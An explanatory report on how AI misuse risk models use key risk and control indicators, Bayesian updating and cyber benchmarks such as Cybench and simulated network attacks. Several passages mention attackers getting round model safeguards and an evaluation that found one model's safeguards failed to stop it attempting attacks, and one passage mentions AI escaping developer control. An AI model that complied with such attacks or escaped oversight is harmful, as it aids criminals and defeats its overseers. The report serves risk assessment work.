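# Key risk indicators and key control indicators for updating AI risk models

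## Risk models and the indicators that feed them

An AI risk model describes the steps by which an AI system could contribute to a serious harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. It produces an estimate, such as dollars of damage a year or the yearly chance of an attack that kills many people. Companies and regulators who have to decide about a new AI system usually start with test scores, counts of blocked requests and incident reports, and they need a way to work out what these imply for real-world harm.

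AI risk models use two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a system's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well safeguards reduce the risk, such as the share of forbidden requests that a filter stops. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms this way for AI; banks and nuclear plants have their own indicator schemes. Campos and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, as do most of the people who have since tried to quantify these models. The literature is young and much of it comes from this one group, so agreement between its papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

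### From hazard to harm

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first write a scenario that links a hazard, such as an AI system's skill at finding software flaws, to a concrete harm, and then quantify each part of it. Each scenario names an actor, a target and a method of attack. By their count, the standard cybersecurity lists of these allow 560 combinations, so they keep only the most relevant, judged by past attacks, plausibility and the likely contribution of AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) worked through nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

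For deliberate misuse, the risk is a product of four factors:

R = N × A × P × D

R is the expected harm per year, N the number of actors, A the number of attempts each actor makes per year, P the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and D the damage per successful attempt. P is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each term is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did.

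In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched, internet-facing application, copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. Without help from AI, Murray and colleagues estimate 10 such groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and $0.8 million of damage per success, which multiply to about $102 million a year. The chance of success is low more because the probabilities of the steps multiply than because any one step is hard. Attackers succeed at getting in 60% of the time, running malicious code 50%, gaining higher privileges 70%, moving to other machines 65% and deploying the ransomware 80%. Each of these steps succeeds at least half the time, but all five together succeed only about 11% of the time, and the remaining steps lower the chance further.

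The inputs are less certain than their product suggests. To estimate 10 groups, the researchers started from an assumed 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger operator. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of the 200 target companies of this kind, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remaining groups get in through software flaws. Their range for the number of groups is 1 to 40. Three rough calculations of attempts per group gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Combining the extremes of the two ranges gives 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, before accounting for any effect of AI.

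### Baseline, uplift and tolerance

The $102 million is a baseline risk, meaning the risk estimated for the same scenario without the help of AI. Under Murray and colleagues' strict definition, criminals in the baseline world may own an AI system, but it cannot solve even the easiest task in the tests that the risk model uses. The researchers could approximate that world because most of their crime statistics date from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. Later modellers will find this harder. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect records of attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it in ways that outsiders cannot see. Some dangers, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, have never had a baseline because they cannot occur without AI.

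Uplift is the change in a person's or group's success, speed or reach that comes from using an AI system. AI can raise P, so that a larger share of attempts succeeds, and the cyber report calls the ratio of the new P to the baseline P "efficacy uplift". It can also raise N × A, the total number of attempts, because attackers work faster or newcomers join in, and the report calls the corresponding ratio "volume uplift". Finally, it can bring larger and better defended victims within reach, an effect for which the report has no simple formula. Because the factors multiply, an AI system that raised each of the four by half would raise the expected harm about fivefold.

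Whether that is too much depends on the risk tolerance, the maximum acceptable level of risk. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than a given percentage chance of a given sum in damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a description of the event with a numerical probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that an AI system enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They follow the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They argue that regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process, and that until then companies should at least write down their own. By late 2025 hardly any had. Stelling, Murray and colleagues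 (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the published safety policies of twelve companies and found none that expressed its tolerance as a product of probability and severity.

Checking a tolerance of this form requires a model to estimate more than average damage. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from a steady run of medium-sized attacks or from one enormous attack every few decades, but the second pattern is more likely to breach a limit on the chance of very large damage. Murray and colleagues therefore give each factor a range and use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor, multiplies them and records the spread of the results. But their ranges reflect only experts' uncertainty about each factor's average value, not how much outcomes vary around that average. They acknowledge that this probably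 understates the total where rare events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately. The simulation therefore supports claims about average yearly damage better than claims about damage in a one-in-a-hundred year.

### How the two kinds of indicator fit together

A yearly probability of damage can't be measured directly, so a risk tolerance must be translated into something engineers can check. Campos and colleagues do this with paired thresholds, one for a key risk indicator (KRI) and one for a key control indicator (KCI). If the KRI reaches its threshold, safeguards must be strong enough for the KCI to meet the matching one. If the developer cannot meet the KCI threshold, development stops until it can.

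The risk model determines what KCI level each KRI level requires. If R(k, c) is the risk that the model gives when the KRI is at k and the KCI is at c, and T is the tolerance, the developer needs R(k, c) ≤ T. Risk rises with k and falls with c, so for a given T and k there is a minimum c that keeps risk within the tolerance. As an invented example, suppose the tolerance for added damage is $50 million a year, and a system with a certain test score would add $200 million a year if criminals could use it freely. Safeguards then have to prevent at least three quarters of the added damage. For a stronger system that would add $400 million, they have to prevent at least seven eighths.

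Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so a developer whose safeguards are as good as it can make them can also work out how capable a system the tolerance still permits. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because few safeguards exist against the most consequential risks and capability is what a developer can vary.

Their own example, which they label as fictional, uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the company must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of causing more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The printed sentence has "below $500M", evidently a slip.) The 60% is the KRI threshold, security level 3 is the KCI threshold, and the 1% and the $500 million together are the tolerance. The security level comes from a published scale of how hard a model is to steal,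 which matters because a thief could run the model without the company's filters.

These figures are not based on a calculation, and according to a footnote to the example, such links are hard to establish with present methods. The capability half of the example soon stopped being hypothetical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the month the framework appeared, solved about 20% of the puzzles. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved either 55% or 60%, as the cyber report by Murray and colleagues gives both figures. A company that had adopted the rule would have had to show that level 3 was enough, which would have required the missing calculation. Stelling and colleagues found no company that justified in advance why its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk below its tolerance.

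### Early signals, late signals and signals from outside

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator counts harm already done. For example, a model's score on a hacking test is a leading indicator, and the number of break-ins in which criminals used the model is a lagging one. The test score is available before a company releases the model and, if the model is still in training, months before anyone could misuse it. That leaves time to act, but it takes a long chain of inference to get from a test score to real crime. Counting break-ins requires much less inference but is only possible after people have been harmed. Campos and colleagues want both kinds of indicator. They suggest that after release, a developer can track real incidents through its own service logs and set thresholds on them in case the earlier modelling was too optimistic.

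Some important signals come from outside the company. Criminals may take up AI more widely, or someone may publish software that lets an existing model carry out longer tasks by itself. Either change raises the risk from a model even if the model itself stays the same, and a company that repeated last year's test unchanged would miss both. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether their policies commit them to monitoring such changes. Ten scored 10% or less, and Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

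### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Jackson and colleagues call the capabilities of AI models "risk sources, not risks in themselves". In the equation, a hacking score bears most directly on P, and only on some of the steps within it. The number of criminal groups, how often they attack and how much a victim loses also depend on policing, profits, backups and insurance. Even P depends on more than the attacker's skill, because a skilled attacker can fail if the victim has walled off one part of its network from another.

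Neither Cybench nor BountyBench, the other test in the nine cyber models, measures the ability to deceive people, though phishing and extortion depend on it. Murray and colleagues used the two tests for those factors because they had nothing better, and they list this as a limitation. The nine models also assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by modifying an AI model that anyone can download. The resulting figures are therefore estimates of risk before safeguards and do not yet include a control indicator, so a closely guarded system and a freely downloadable one with the same test score would get the same risk estimate.

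Tests can also understate risk. Murray and colleagues point out that a capability that looks harmless when tested alone may become dangerous when combined with another capability, or with a tool the tester did not supply.

A threshold on a test score is still useful. It is easy to check and hard to dispute, and a company can use it to trigger a response without estimating harm. But the company cannot use it to decide how strong that response should be, because without a measure of risk it cannot tell how much risk a safeguard has removed.

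### Where the numbers come from

Jackson and colleagues sort the data for risk models into three types, one of which is experimental data from tests, simulations and trials. In their view, test results are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and of little use for estimating how likely anyone is to use it or what the consequences would be. Trials that compare people working with and without AI measure uplift more directly, as do exercises in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. But both are expensive, and their results apply only to the AI model tested, which a newer one soon replaces. Murray and colleagues chose standardised tests for their risk models largely because anyone can run them cheaply on each new system.

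Historical data are records of events, such as incident databases and reports on criminal groups. They can supply the baseline values of N, A and D, which no laboratory test can, and they can be used to check the model afterwards. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly statistics show no rise, the model probably contains an error. But the records have large gaps, because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Public trackers of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part in exploiting them, and estimates of the damage from attacks differ widely between sources.

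Expert judgement covers what tests and incident archives cannot. Neither can show how often a criminal group would get into a company's network if its AI system could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty, so modellers ask specialists in a structured procedure (expert elicitation) and combine their answers. This is slow and subject to the usual biases, and it depends on the other two sources because experts struggle to give informed answers without data to calibrate on. Some models combine all three sources in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their dependencies through which new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues leave open how much weight a test result should carry against an incident report or an expert's estimate.

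## How new evidence changes a risk estimate

A new test score changes a risk estimate by changing the risk model's inputs, such as the chance that an attacker gets into a company's network. Analysts can also compare the model's output with a count of real attacks and revise the estimate if the two differ. An example with invented, round numbers can show both calculations.

### From a test score to a safeguard requirement

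Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack two companies a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. An attack therefore succeeds 1% of the time, and 200 attacks produce 2 successes a year on average. If each successful attack costs $5 million, the baseline risk is $10 million a year.

A developer then tests a new AI system. Experts conclude from its score that criminals who used it freely would get through the first step 30% of the time, and that 20 more groups would join in.

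| | Baseline | With the new AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of success, step 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance of success, step 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of success, step 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Successes per year | 2 | 3.6 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $18 million |

The easier first step alone would add $5 million, and the extra groups alone would add $2 million. The remaining $1 million of the increase comes from the extra groups also having an easier first step.

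If the risk tolerance is $12 million a year and the baseline is $10 million, only $2 million of the added $8 million in damage can remain, so safeguards must remove at least 75% of the added damage. If a key control indicator later shows that they remove only 60%, the estimate rises to $13.2 million, which is above the developer's tolerance.

### Bayes' rule

The calculation so far takes the new step probability and the new number of groups as certain. In practice a test score is only a clue to how much criminals would gain, and analysts need a rule for how far a clue should move them. Bayes' rule starts from the odds that a hypothesis is true before the evidence arrives (the prior odds) and gives the odds afterwards (the posterior odds):

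posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose the analysts think the new AI system is equally likely to give criminals strong help or weak help. The first step succeeds 40% of the time with strong help and 20% with weak help, which averages to the 30% in the table. Investigators then pick one attempt at random and find that the attacker got past the first step. A success is twice as likely with strong help, so the odds of strong help go from 1:1 to 2:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 67%.

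Evidence that would probably have turned up anyway has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change the estimate very little, however alarming it looks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites industry counts of 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. This fourfold rise supports the view that AI has increased phishing only to the extent that such a rise is more likely with AI than without it. Phishing was profitable before criminals had chatbots, so the ratio may be modest.

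### How a Bayesian network passes evidence between steps

A Bayesian network applies the same rule to many variables at once. Each variable is a node with a few possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. The modeller supplies starting probabilities for nodes with no incoming arrows, and conditional probabilities for the rest.

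In the invented example, one node represents the quality of the AI system's help, with arrows to the first and second steps. Suppose the second step succeeds 35% of the time with strong help and 15% with weak help, which averages to the 25% in the table. Once investigators know that an attacker got past the first step, the probability of strong help rises to 67%. This raises that attacker's chance of success at the second step from 25% to 28%, even though nobody has observed the second step.

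This link also affects the estimate before any evidence arrives. The formula for P multiplies the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*, so the right figure for the second step is 28%, and an attempt succeeds 1.7% of the time instead of 1.5%. That makes 4.1 successes a year, rather than the 3.6 in the table. A modeller who asked experts about each step in isolation and multiplied the averages would underestimate the risk.

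Jackson and colleagues think real AI capabilities move together in this way, since a system that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for hiding it. Most current risk models still assume that their parameters are independent. One reason is the effort required, since five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45. The conditional probabilities multiply too, because a node with arrows from five two-state nodes needs one for each of their 32 combinations.

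A result can also change the estimated probability of its causes. If investigators pick one attempt at random and find that all three steps succeeded, the probability of strong help rises from 50% to 82%. But investigators usually hear about an attack because it succeeded, and at least one of 240 attempts would probably succeed even with weak help (a 76% chance, compared with nearly 100% with strong help). Learning only that some attack succeeded should therefore raise the probability of strong help to just 57%, so an analyst who treated a news report of an attack as a random sample would overestimate it.

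The arrows can represent alternative routes as well as shared causes. Murray and colleagues use an "OR gate" where any one of several routes is enough for success. If two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). In the example, the first step's probability could have risen from 0.20 to 0.30 because the AI system opened a second route in that works 12.5% of the time, since 1 − 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.30.

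### Updating on a count of incidents

Suppose that criminals have used the AI system for half a year with no effective safeguards, and that analysts have counted the successful attacks. For simplicity, the analysts return to the earlier estimate of 3.6 a year. They treat this figure as uncertain and ask how much the count should change it.

The usual method combines a Poisson distribution with a gamma distribution. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when incidents happen independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of exactly k incidents in t years is (λt)ᵏ e^(−λt) / k!. The gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers, describes the analysts' uncertainty about λ. It has a shape parameter α and a rate parameter β, and its mean is α/β.

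Using a gamma distribution with a Poisson distribution makes the update easy to calculate. The gamma curve is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), and the part of the Poisson formula that depends on λ is λᵏ e^(−λt). Multiplying them, as Bayes' rule requires, gives λ^(α+k−1) e^(−(β+t)λ), which is another gamma curve. The update therefore adds the number of incidents, k, to the shape, α, and the time observed, t, to the rate, β.

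new mean = (α + k) / (β + t)

The analysts choose a shape of 1.8 and a rate of 0.5 years, which gives the required mean of 3.6 incidents a year. This prior carries as much weight as half a year of observation with 1.8 incidents. If six incidents occur in the next half-year, an observed rate of 12 a year, the new mean is (1.8 + 6) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 7.8 a year. This is halfway between 3.6 and 12 because the prior and the data each represent half a year.

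Giving the original model a weight of half a year is a judgement about how far to trust it. If the analysts had given it a weight of two years, with a shape of 7.2 and a rate of 2, the same six incidents would have raised the estimate only to 5.3. *Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes the same method for expert opinion. The expert's confidence determines a weight, which works like the size of an imaginary data set, and real data then add to it. This makes the judgement visible, but analysts cannot derive the right weight from the mathematics.

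The time in the formula is a simple measure of exposure, the amount of activity over which incidents could have occurred. Six incidents imply a lower rate per user if the number of people using the AI system tripled during the half-year than if it stayed the same. Analysts with usage records could replace years with numbers of users or runs, so that growth in use isn't mistaken for growth in danger per use.

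### What unreported incidents do to the estimate

So far the analysts have assumed that they hear about every successful attack. If they hear about only a fraction r of them, and whether an attack becomes known does not depend on anything else in the model, half a year of watching is worth less than half a year. The formula becomes:

new mean = (α + k) / (β + r × t)

If half of all attacks are reported, six known incidents give an estimate of 7.8 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 10.4 attacks a year. Correcting for underreporting less than doubles the estimate because the prior still influences it, and the prior has more influence when the data are poorer.

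Missing reports matter even more when there are no known incidents. Half a year without a known incident lowers the estimate to 1.8 if every attack would have become known, but only to 3.3 if one in ten would have. The table shows the consequences for the developer, assuming that each successful attack causes $5 million in damage, the baseline is $10 million and the tolerance is $12 million.

| Known incidents in half a year | Share of attacks reported | Estimated successes per year | Expected damage per year | Share of added damage that safeguards must remove |
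|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count yet | – | 3.6 | $18 million | 75% |
| 6 | All | 7.8 | $39 million | 93% |
| 6 | Half | 10.4 | $52 million | 95% |
| 0 | All | 1.8 | $9 million | None |
| 0 | One in ten | 3.3 | $16.4 million | 69% |

The last two rows use the same evidence, six months with no reported attacks. If every attack is reported, the developer could argue that no safeguards are necessary, but if only one in ten is, the developer still has to remove more than two thirds of the added damage. A developer that cites a lack of reported attacks therefore needs to show how likely it was to hear about one.

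The last column also assumes that the baseline has stayed at 2 successes a year. Analysts can't confirm this from the incident count, because it covers all successful attacks, with or without AI. In the six-incident rows, some of the excess might come from a baseline that was too low from the start. In the row with full reporting and no incidents, the estimate falls below the baseline, so the analysts would have to revise the baseline as well.

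Analysts can also use Bayes' rule when they don't know the reporting rate, as is often the case. Suppose they consider full reporting and one-in-ten reporting equally likely. Under the prior, the chance of a half-year without reports is 29% with full reporting and 84% with one-in-ten reporting. Seeing no reports for a half-year therefore raises the probability of one-in-ten reporting from 50% to 75%, and the combined estimate falls somewhat, to 2.9 successes a year.

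Evidence can also overstate a risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds* warns that industry reports may exaggerate some threats, such as phishing, because their publishers sell protection against them.

### Evidence that should count only once

If two pieces of evidence share a source, the second should move the estimate less than the first. Suppose a high score on a hacking test is twice as likely when an AI system gives strong help as when it does not. One high score moves the odds of strong help from 1:1 to 2:1. A high score on a second, unrelated test of the same quality moves them to 4:1, a probability of 80%. But if the second test mostly repeats the same puzzles, a high score on it is almost certain after the first, so the odds should stay close to 2:1. An analyst who multiplied the ratios as if the tests were unrelated would be too confident.

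Incident counts have the same weakness. If three of the six incidents turn out to be second reports of the other three, the estimate falls from 7.8 to 4.8. A subtler case is six companies being attacked through the same software flaw in the same week. These attacks are separate, but they violate the Poisson assumption that incidents happen independently, so they provide much less evidence about the long-run rate than six attacks with different causes would.

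Murray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by tying each parameter of their risk models to a single test. They also leave out steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier step. By using only one test per parameter, they ignore whatever a second test could add, and they hope later models will combine several tests into one underlying measure of ability. Their baselines already draw on historical incident reports, so anyone who updates these models must avoid counting the same attacks again.

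When many parameters rely on one test and that test misses an ability the AI system has, every estimate based on that test is too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a model explicitly included the probability of such a miss, this probability would outweigh every other parameter.

### Why old incidents lose weight

The gamma-Poisson rule assumes a steady rate, so an incident from five years ago counts as much as one from last week. Rates are rarely so stable. Halim (2019) found that on offshore oil and gas installations in US waters, failures due to design flaws and to poor safety analysis of individual jobs became rarer over time, but failures from most other causes became more frequent. The rates of AI incidents may change faster, because attackers and AI developers change their methods much faster than oil platforms age.

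A simple remedy is to multiply the old evidence by a weight w between 0 and 1 before adding the new. In the earlier case with six incidents and full reporting, the shape is 7.8 and the rate is 1.0. If companies then repair the flaw that most attackers were using, the next half-year might bring only one incident. With no discount, the new estimate is (7.8 + 1) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 5.9 a year. If the analysts set w to 0.5 for everything before the repair, it is (3.9 + 1) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 4.9 a year. An estimate from the recent half-year alone would be 2 a year.

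Halving both numbers leaves the old average at 7.8 but makes the analysts less sure of it, so new data can move it further. The time must be discounted as well as the incidents, because discounting the six incidents but keeping the full half-year in which they occurred would make the past look safer than it was.

As with the strength of the prior, there is no formula for the right weight. A low weight on old counts makes the estimate react quickly to real change but also to chance, and a high weight makes it react slowly to both. Halim instead lets the rate rise or fall along a curve and estimates the curve from the data, but this needs a longer record than AI incidents offer. Analysts can also discount old counts after specific events instead of by date, because a new version of an AI system or a change in its safeguards is a better reason to distrust those counts than the passing of twelve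 months.

The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop took a similar view of when to revise a whole risk model. They did not agree on how often to do it, but generally thought that models should be revised when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. A much more capable AI system, a new type of attack campaign or the failure of a central assumption would each be enough. To notice that an assumption had failed, modellers would have to keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each and their confidence in it. Otherwise they could keep updating a model with new incident counts long after the attack it describes has become obsolete.

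### What the process industries contribute

Engineers at chemical plants and on oil platforms have faced the same problem for longer. They traditionally estimated a plant's risk at the design stage and left the estimate fixed while the equipment aged. Dynamic risk assessment updates the estimate during operation. *Overview on Dynamic Approaches to Risk Management in Process Facilities* (Villa, Paltrinieri and Cozzani, 2015) traces the first full method for such plants to work by Meel and Seider in 2006.

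*Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Accident Precursor Data and Bayesian Theory* (Kalantarnia, 2009) describes a five-step method for updating a risk estimate. Engineers first draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. They give each system a prior probability of failure, then record how often it works and fails in operation. They use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with this record into a posterior probability of failure. Finally, they estimate the damage at the end of each branch and recalculate the risk.

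The records consist mostly of near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but did not. A plant may never have had a major explosion, but smaller incidents have tested its alarms and valves many times. AI risk models could use the same idea, because attacks that stop halfway provide evidence about the steps they reached.

For a step that either succeeds or fails, the beta distribution takes the place of the gamma curve. It has settings a and b and a mean of a / (a + b). After n attempts with s successes, the new mean is (a + s) / (a + b + n). In the invented example, a = 5 and b = 15 give the second step its mean of 0.25. Investigators then study 20 attacks that got past the first step and find that 8 also passed the second. The new estimate is 13/40, or 0.325, and the expected number of successes rises from 3.6 to 4.7 a year. The estimate can rise before anyone loses money, because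 all eight attacks might have failed at the third step.

Kalantarnia tested the method on 1993 data from a nuclear plant that had twice lost its outside power supply. The prior for a failure of emergency power had a = 0.497 and b = 217.302, which gives a probability of about 0.228%. Emergency power worked both times, so the beta rule lowers the estimate to about 0.226%. The change is small because the prior counts as much as more than 200 tests. AI risk modellers have no comparable record behind their priors, so the same formula would change their estimates much more.

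Kalantarnia's method also forecasts the number of events in the next period, allowing for uncertainty about the rate. Analysts can use this forecast to identify results too surprising for a routine update. In the invented example, the prior gave a 5% chance of six or more incidents in the first half-year. After a result that unlikely, analysts should examine the model's structure as well as update the estimate.

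Villa and colleagues describe a two-stage method, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, for events too rare to count at one site. Analysts pool data from many similar sites to form a prior, then update it with the record of the site they are assessing. But when *Operational risk assessment of chemical industries by exploiting accident databases* used a public database to estimate incident rates at chemical companies, its predictions for particular plants and chemicals differed from those for the industry as a whole. A rate pooled across AI developers could similarly mislead about a particular developer if their products and safeguards differ.

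Another method in Villa and colleagues' survey, the Risk Barometer, works directly from control indicators. Engineers measure how well each safety barrier is performing, combine the measurements into a weighted sum and track how the risk changes over time. The result is easy to read, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule because experts choose the weights.

None of these calculations can reveal an accident that the model leaves out, because a scenario with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Villa and colleagues describe a separate procedure for this problem, DyPASI, in which engineers search databases for early warnings of unusual accidents and add new scenarios to the diagram. An AI risk model would need a similar procedure, because attackers look for routes that defenders have not considered.

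The evidence that dynamic assessment prevents accidents is weaker than its advocates suggest. Villa and colleagues consider its effectiveness proven by applications to disasters such as the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon blowout. But the researchers already knew how those cases ended, and a rise in estimated risk before a known disaster does not show how often similar rises occurred at plants that had no accident.

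The method also doesn't fully carry over to AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI systems operate in settings too open for that. Criminals also change their behaviour to get round an alarm, which a mechanical part such as a valve doesn't do.

### What published AI risk models do so far

Murray and colleagues use test scores to update their estimates, which is the first kind of update in the example. Experts estimate most parameters for about five hypothetical AI systems, each able to solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The researchers then draw a curve through the answers for each parameter. When a new AI system appears, they can use its test score to read new values off the curves and recalculate the risk. The new values replace the old ones, so this step does not use Bayes'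 rule, which would combine the new evidence with a prior.

The models use a Bayesian network to combine estimates, not to learn from incidents. The network covers a single year and stays fixed during that year. The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, so an expert's pessimism about every step carries through to the result. However, the models do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

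Murray and colleagues judged that reports of incidents involving AI were too scarce for robust statistics and that old reports were a poor guide to new systems. They propose adding such reports as more data become available. For now, a better test score raises their risk estimate automatically, but a year of unexpected attacks would change it only if someone revised the baseline or consulted the experts again.

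*Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes combining test results, threat reports and expert opinion in one network, where new evidence updates every node. It uses phishing to illustrate how to choose variables, such as the growth in AI-enabled attacks and the quality of phishing detection. The paper presents the approach as a research programme and warns that such a network works only if someone keeps supplying evidence and regularly reviews its structure.

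Jackson and colleagues suggest running several risk models side by side. Weather forecasters already do this with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to the models that have predicted best. Forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather every day, but no AI risk model yet has a record of outcomes from which to calculate such weights.

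## Capability and behaviour tests as risk indicators

The risk models of Murray and colleagues use only one kind of information about a particular AI system, its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that testers can run on any system. A benchmark is useful in these models only while scores on it keep rising as systems become more dangerous. Some of the best-known hacking benchmarks no longer meet that condition because the newest systems solve nearly all the tasks.

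### Choosing a benchmark

Murray and colleagues use three criteria to choose a benchmark as a key risk indicator. The best systems must score well below the maximum, so that the benchmark can still separate stronger systems from weaker ones. Researchers must accept the benchmark as a meaningful measure, which Murray and colleagues judge from its citations and its place on influential leaderboards. The benchmark's tasks must also match a step in the risk scenario, and outside experts confirm this match before anyone estimates a probability.

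To keep the estimation simple, the method has some restrictions that later work could relax. It excludes benchmarks in which another AI system grades the answers, because changing the grader would invalidate the old scores. It favours a few substantial, realistic tasks over thousands of multiple-choice questions. It also requires the tasks to be ranked by difficulty, so that a system that solves a hard task can be assumed to solve every easier one.

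That last assumption is doubtful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware that Irregular sorts into four difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite. If a system can do better on harder tasks than on easier ones, the hardest task it solves is a poor summary of its ability.

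The criteria also conflict, because a benchmark needs time to collect citations and AI systems improve in the meantime. Scores on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues chose, rose quickly. The website TakeOverBench lists 10% for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic's own tests then gave 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 puzzles, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. It now considers Cybench saturated. A risk model that relies on Cybench would give any stronger system the same estimate as Claude Opus 4.6.

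The other choice, *BountyBench* (2025), contains 25 real software systems and 40 "bounties", flaws that companies paid people for reporting. An AI system has to detect a new flaw, exploit a given one or repair it. A summary by the Stanford AI Lab gives scores of 40% to 67.5% on exploiting and 45% to 60% on repairing for one group of AI agents, so higher scores were still possible in 2025. It is unclear whether this is still true of current systems, because the results database in Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* covers ten agents and only 28% of the possible combinations of agent and task, and no scores for the leading 2026 systems appear to be public. BountyBench would therefore have to be run again before it could be used in a current risk model.

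### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Hacking puzzles mostly test separate skills, but a criminal has to complete a sequence of steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI systems can complete such sequences on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the system tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The AI system starts with access to the network, so the test covers what an attacker does after getting in.

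| Reported in | AI system | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 22 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | – |
| July 2026 | Strongest US models | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |

The April figures come from AISI, the May figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the July figures from a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both had perfect scores on Cybench, but only Mythos Preview could finish this attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in the comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks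 that people first used were close to the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks.

However, ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If analysts start with no opinion about a system's chance of completing the attack (a beta distribution with a = b = 1), three completions in ten give a 95% range of 11% to 61%, and six in ten give 31% to 83%. Even ten failures are compatible with a success rate of about 28%. AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 was two completions in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The later change to three means very little. Analysts learn more per attempt from the average number of steps completed, because it also uses the failed attempts, much as chemical engineers learn from near misses.

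Kimi K3's single completion matters because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model, and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The first completion by any AI system came about three months before the first by one intended for free download.

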